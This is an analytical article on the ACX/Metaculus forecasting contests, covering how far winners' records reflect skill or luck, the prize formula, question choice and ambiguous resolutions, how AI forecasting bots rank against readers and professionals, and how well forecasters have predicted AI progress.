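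But Karger entered Full Mode, so he had more information than most of that field. He started from Manifold's prices and the Blind Mode forecasts of superforecasters. He kept only the superforecasters who had given each of the S&P 500 and bitcoin a 30% to 80% chance of rising, which he considered the only reasonable range. Then he made his own adjustments, especially where there had been recent news. If he is compared only with the 460 Full Mode entrants, the chance of a repeat by luck is about 7%.

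A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that beating Metaculus was less impressive because Karger could see its forecasts. Alexander agreed, but noted that most other Full Mode entrants had the same advantage and still did worse than Metaculus. Campbell, who beat Karger under the first method, said he didn't research anything too much and consulted Metaculus on a few questions.

Wildeford, a superforecaster and co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has a longer record. He came 20th of 508 in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th of 3,295 in Blind Mode and 12th of 460 in Full Mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) named him the winner of the 2025 contest, which had 2,975 participants. His record has no 2024 result because Metaculus had asked Alexander to delay announcing the winners while it sorted out "some complications", as Alexander explained in *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus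 Forecasting Contest* (2025).

Wildeford's three earlier results were all in the top 4%, which is hard to explain by chance and is good evidence that he is an excellent forecaster. His first place in 2025 adds less evidence than it seems to, because somebody had to win and he probably needed luck as well. A forecaster who is reliably in the top 2% to 4% would usually finish between 60th and 120th in a field of 2,975.

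A reader proposed a more direct test, which was to simulate a contest among equally skilled entrants. For each question, the computer would draw thousands of forecasts from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the real ones. If the best simulated entrant did as well as the real winner, the winner's score would be no evidence of unusual skill. The reader thought this a better comparison than the average entrant or a forecast of 50% on every question, since the best of several thousand people will look impressive even if they are all guessing.

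Another reader replied that checking how past winners do next time gives much the same information and is easier to interpret. That check does need fewer assumptions. The simulation, as another commenter described it, would treat each person's answers to different questions as independent, but Kupyn deliberately linked his, and many people's answers to related questions depend on each person's view of the economy or the war. Ignoring those links would make the simulated totals vary too little, so real winners would look more skilled than they were.

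The simulation would also have to reproduce the lopsided shape of the real scores. In 2022 the worst entrant scored about six standard deviations worse than average, while the winner scored less than two better. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would predict a winning score of around 17, much better than the actual 25.68. None of the readers who discussed such a simulation reported trying it.

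### Sharing out the prize money

In the 2024 contest, Metaculus paid prizes ranging from $1,000 for 1st place to $200 for 5th, and nothing for 6th. For 2025 it raised the prize pool to $10,000 but spread the money much more widely, so the people who came 1st to 5th each got about $100. When the contest opened, a reader on Astral Codex Ten estimated that each of the top 20 would get $100, and told a disgruntled former participant that he no longer had to gamble to win a prize.

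The 2025 contest page gives no prize formula, so Metaculus's general one presumably applied. If T is a forecaster's total peer score, then:

- prize = pool × T² / (sum of T² over everyone with a positive total)

Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain illustrated the formula for Metaculus with a $1,000 pool. A forecaster with a total of 1,200 wins $762. An equally good forecaster who joined halfway through has a total of 600 and wins $190.

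Metaculus considered making prizes directly proportional to the total, but found that this gave everyone a tiny share. Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that making them proportional to the square of the total would have given the top forecaster 21% of the pool on average in past tournaments, compared with 41% under the previous system. The 2025 winner's share was only about 1%, but that is plausible with so many entrants. If the totals had followed a bell curve, the best of 2,975 would have earned roughly $80. Metaculus also redistributes any prize below $50 to people with higher scores. If the largest prize was about $100, the pool must have gone to between 100 and 200 people.

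Metaculus describes the formula as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions, but the 36 in the 2025 contest may not be enough. The expected value of T² is the square of the average total plus the variance of the total, so a more variable score still raises the expected prize. The average total grows in proportion to the number of questions, and its square grows faster than the variance, so accuracy matters more in a longer contest.

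Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening, while everyone else says 70%. The forecaster can answer honestly or exaggerate to 90%. The table uses zero for T² when the total is negative, and does not apply the $50 minimum.

| Answer | Average total, 36 questions | Expected T², 36 questions | Average total, 360 questions | Expected T², 360 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
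| 80% (honest) | +93 | 22,600 | +926 | 1,025,000 |
| 90% (exaggerated) | −67 | 33,800 | −672 | 154,000 |

With 36 questions, exaggerating turns a good average score into a bad one but raises the expected prize by about half. If there are 360 questions, the expected prize is nearly seven times as large for honest forecasts as for exaggerated ones. Sylvain is therefore right to tell forecasters that honest forecasts maximize the total score, but in a contest of this length they may not maximize the prize.

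Sharing the money also does nothing to discourage people who, like Stein-Perlman, are playing for glory. Wildeford won about as much money in 2025 as the four people behind him, but Alexander wrote a paragraph about Wildeford and told readers that the results suggested they should rely on his blog. Alexander named the other four in one sentence and said he didn't know who they were.

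## Question choice, AI questions and AI entrants

A high score can also reflect what an entrant happened to know. When the 2023 contest opened, a reader objected on Astral Codex Ten that most of the questions were "very specific to the interests of the Bay Area rationalist community", and that good answers would depend on having read recent press releases from SpaceX and OpenAI, having hailed taxis in San Francisco, or knowing how stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value) are supposed to work. An analyst might then conclude that using LessWrong makes people better forecasters, when its users were just up to date on the topics they like to discuss.

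"Most" is too strong, since the first 26 of the 50 questions were about wars, other world events, and American and British politics. But about a dozen of the rest fit the description, which is enough to affect the rankings because a small change in score can move an entrant many places. The five-minute limit in Blind Mode also made prior knowledge more useful. However, LessWrong users did not do significantly better than other entrants in 2022, so any advantage they had that year was probably small.

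Anyone with the 2023 file could test the objection by ranking entrants on the 26 political questions and again on the technology questions. If the people who did best on technology were only average on politics, familiarity would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

For 2026, Metaculus asked blog readers to propose the questions and gave ten of them a total of $3,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* asked for objective outcomes, such as whether Congress's approval rating would be above 40% on a given date, rather than whether Congress would "do a good job". All the final questions came from readers. Using readers' questions stops one person's interests from dominating, but it can do little about the original objection because the people proposing and answering the questions read the same blog.

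The complaints about the 2026 set were different. One reader on Astral Codex Ten saw "a large American bias", and another was disappointed that most of the questions were American ones found on any prediction market. If they are right, the contest now favours people who follow American news over those who follow SpaceX.

### Comparing scores between contests

What counts as a good score also depends on the questions. Entropic Thoughts calculated that the Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.17 on the 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite outcome in the 2025 ACX contest. The community scored about 0.07 on Vox's 2025 contest, which shared some questions with the ACX contest but whose other questions were much easier.

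A crowd could get both scores while being equally skilful in the two contests. A forecaster who states an event's true probability, p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). Such a forecaster would average about 0.07 in a contest where the likelier outcome of every question had a 92% chance, and about 0.17 where it had a 78% chance.

The forecaster who wrote the retrospective did about equally well relative to other people in the ACX and Vox contests, though he scored 0.21 in the first and 0.12 in the second. The community beat him by 0.04 in the ACX contest and by about 0.05 in Vox's. A Brier score of 0.23 had earned him 17th place out of 378 in a tournament at the end of 2024, while a better score of 0.21 put him 138th out of 2,087 in that year's ACX contest.

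Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that getting every question right is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters have to be compared with each other. Peer scores do this, but they depend on who else takes part. One 2026 entrant skipped any question if he couldn't find a market price to copy within seconds. It is easier to beat entrants like him by ten points than to beat professionals by the same margin.

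### The AI questions

The table lists the AI questions from the 2023 contest and those from later contests that participants discussed. The 2023 probabilities are Manifold prices from mid-February, after a trader had moved each price with his bet.

| Year | Event | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 91% | Yes |
| 2023 | An AI model can generate videos of at least ten seconds | 85% | Yes |
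| 2023 | An image generator wins a bet for Alexander | About 70% | Judge had not ruled when the year ended |
| 2023 | An AI succeeds in a programming test against a human standard | 42% | No |
| 2023 | A deepfake does real harm | 39% | Yes |
| 2023 | Self-driving taxis are available at rush hour | 21% | No |
| 2025 | US residents can order Starbucks through a major AI interface | 75% | Annulled |
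| 2025 | A rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher appears on Joe Rogan's podcast | Not reported | Yes |
| 2026 | The US enacts an AI safety law or executive order | Not reported | Contest still running |
| 2026 | An AI song reaches the top 20 | Not reported | Contest still running |

The crowd did reasonably well on the five 2023 questions with a clear result. The prices implied a total of 2.8 expected events, and three happened. This is weak evidence because, if the questions were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 0.9, so two or four events would also have been unremarkable.

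The later contests add almost nothing about AI. Metaculus annulled the Starbucks question on 30 January 2025, one day before the contest deadline. *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) lists about 1,300 forecasters, but their 75% forecast was never tested. The Joe Rogan question has more to do with his choice of guests than with AI. The retrospective's author had put the chance too low, partly because he forgot that "AI safety researcher" was becoming a more common job.

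Alexander also steered the 2025 contest away from technical measures of AI progress. He wanted questions that would interest many people and could be judged fairly, and he promised readers no "AI benchmark #44523". That probably made the contest more fun, but benchmark scores are among the few AI outcomes that need little interpretation.

### Forecasting the judge

One entrant in 2023 listed seven questions on which his uncertainty was mostly about how the judge would rule. Four were among the six AI questions in the table, and three were among the contest's other 44 questions.

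The image-generator question depended on a bet Alexander had made. He announced that he had won, but the judge, Edwin Chen, disagreed. The programming question used "an average big tech company employee" as a standard, which presumably meant a software engineer. A reader pointed out that the average employee of these companies probably works in an Amazon warehouse or moderates content for Meta.

Question 47, on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI), required that the harm "come directly from the victim believing the deepfake". A reader asked whether it would count if Alice faked a video of Bob committing a crime and a jury convicted him, since Bob is the victim but the police and jury believe the video. Read literally, the rule excludes this case, although it is an obvious example of a deepfake doing harm.

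Another reader thought that the event in question 47 had arguably happened in 2022, when a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. He thought it highly probable that the video had upset someone, but could not name anyone. So the answer also depended on whether being upset counts as harm and whether the judge needed an identifiable victim.

A probability for this question therefore combines a forecast about deepfakes with a forecast about the judge. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance of an event that meets a loose reading and a 10% chance of one that meets a strict reading. If they think the judge has a 34% chance of choosing the loose reading, their answer should be:

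0.34 × 0.95 + 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.39

This matches the market price, but the person is nearly certain that deepfakes will do harm in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks harmful deepfakes are fairly unlikely but expects a loose reading could give the same answer. The price alone doesn't show which of these the crowd believed.

The year's events did not settle the question, so traders were unsure how it would resolve and the price stayed near 90% until the end. It resolved Yes, and a trader who had bet on No wrote afterwards that he still didn't know which news article had counted or who had been harmed.

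The same reader said that question 50, on video generation, had definitely come true in 2022, citing Google's Imagen Video and a similar model from Meta. Whether he was right depends on whether the question was about such a model existing or about someone releasing one in 2023. Another commenter asked what would happen to any question whose event happened before the year began.

Question 50 was easy to meet in another way, because the videos had to last ten seconds but did not have to be good. That helps explain why Metaculus gave it a probability in the low 90s. The trader who bet on Yes found all the available video generators disappointing and "rather useless", but had no doubt that they counted. The crowd's correct forecast is little evidence that it could predict how good AI video would become.

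With so few questions, one ruling can change how accurate the crowd appears. The 2023 prices for the five resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.125. If the judge had ruled No on the deepfake question, the average would have been 0.081, and two questions would have resolved Yes instead of three.

More detailed criteria can help. In 2026 a reader said his estimate for the AI song question ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on whether it covered songs with AI vocals, AI-drafted lyrics or a few AI-made loops. Another reader told him that Metaculus gives the criteria on each question's page. But detailed criteria don't prevent every problem. The Starbucks question had them and was still annulled.

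### Bots in the 2025 contest

Alexander said he was most excited about the bots in the 2025 contest, because he wanted to see how they ranked against his best readers. In the results he announced on Astral Codex Ten, GreeneiBot2 came 9th of 2,975 participants and metac-o1+asknews came 11th. Peter Wildeford and seven others finished ahead of both.

Metaculus runs the bot metac-o1+asknews, which gave OpenAI's o1 model a summary of recent news from a service called AskNews. Metaculus uses much the same prompt for all its own bots. In it, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about, and adds that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

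An independent maker built GreeneiBot2. The maker says it runs several research tools in parallel, gets forecasts from language models, and combines the results of multiple runs. The maker also mentions GPT-5, which came out after the January 2025 deadline, so the version that entered the contest must have been different.

Entropic Thoughts gives the number of entrants as 4,557, and Alexander wrote of more than 4,500 when he asked for the 2026 questions. Neither explains the difference from 2,975. The larger figure probably includes about 1,600 people who started forecasting on Metaculus after the January snapshot, too late to be ranked in the contest.

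Alexander did not say how many bots took part, which matters because the best of many bots might just be lucky. But if there were 100 bots and their ranks were random, the chance of two or more finishing in the top 11 would be only about 5%. Both bots also did well in other tournaments. GreeneiBot2 had come 3rd in the last bot tournament of 2024, according to Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, and Metaculus's o1 bot won the next one.

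A bot's rank can still overstate its skill because bots rarely skip questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and bots. One of Metaculus's bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. Everyone who beat it was in this smaller group, and most of the people it beat had answered too few questions for a high total.

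This probably matters less in the ACX contest, which people can finish in one sitting. Even if only a tenth of the 2,975 participants had answered most of the questions, 9th place would still be in about the top 3% of that group.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has a harder test for bots. It pays a prize pool to independent bot-makers, picks the ten bots that do best on one set of questions, and takes the median of their forecasts on the yes-or-no questions in a second set. Ten professional forecasters also answer the second set, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, where zero would mean the two groups did equally well.

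| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For yes-or-no questions, this score works like a peer score with a single opponent. A score of −20 means that, on a geometric average, the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. If the two teams were equal, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

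The entries for the 2025 ACX contest date from January 2025, when a team of the ten best bots was still losing badly to professionals. Two bots finished in the top 11 among nearly 3,000 blog readers. Their ranks are good evidence that they were better than most readers, but not that they had caught up with the best human forecasters.

By 2026 the bots had nearly matched the professionals. In the spring comparison, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score at −4.87 to 2.37 and warned against treating the result as a tie. Individual professionals kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

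A team's score depends heavily on which bots are in it. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026, far worse than the top ten. Adding forecasters to an aggregate helps only if their information outweighs their errors, and for most of these bots it apparently didn't.

Karger's employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, also compares AI systems with human forecasters, using a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap was closing. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus's comparison, which also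 finds almost no gap, because the professionals there make new forecasts each season.

### Forecasts about AI

None of this shows that people or bots are good at forecasting AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says he thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI has since solved one.

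A single surprise of this kind proves little, because 5% events should happen one time in twenty and people remember the ones that do. A better test is to choose the questions in advance and then check all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a tournament it held in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The results of the first 38 questions to resolve appear in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament. They include four measures of AI progress:

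| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

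Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results partly reflect improvements in language models, so they are better seen as one large error about the speed of AI progress than as four separate ones.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

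Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the forecasts were made. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated progress on fixing software (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%) and underestimated it on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

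The ACX questions fit this pattern, but they add very little evidence for it. The crowd's total for 2023 was about right, but the forecasts covered less than a year. Two of the three events that happened were the release of an expected product and a video generator that only had to meet a low standard. Neither required the crowd to foresee a sudden improvement. The tournament's forecasters had to look up to three years ahead, which left more time for unexpected progress.

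A good forecasting record may not be much of a guide on longer-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so their records did not show which side of the disagreement about those risks was more credible. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
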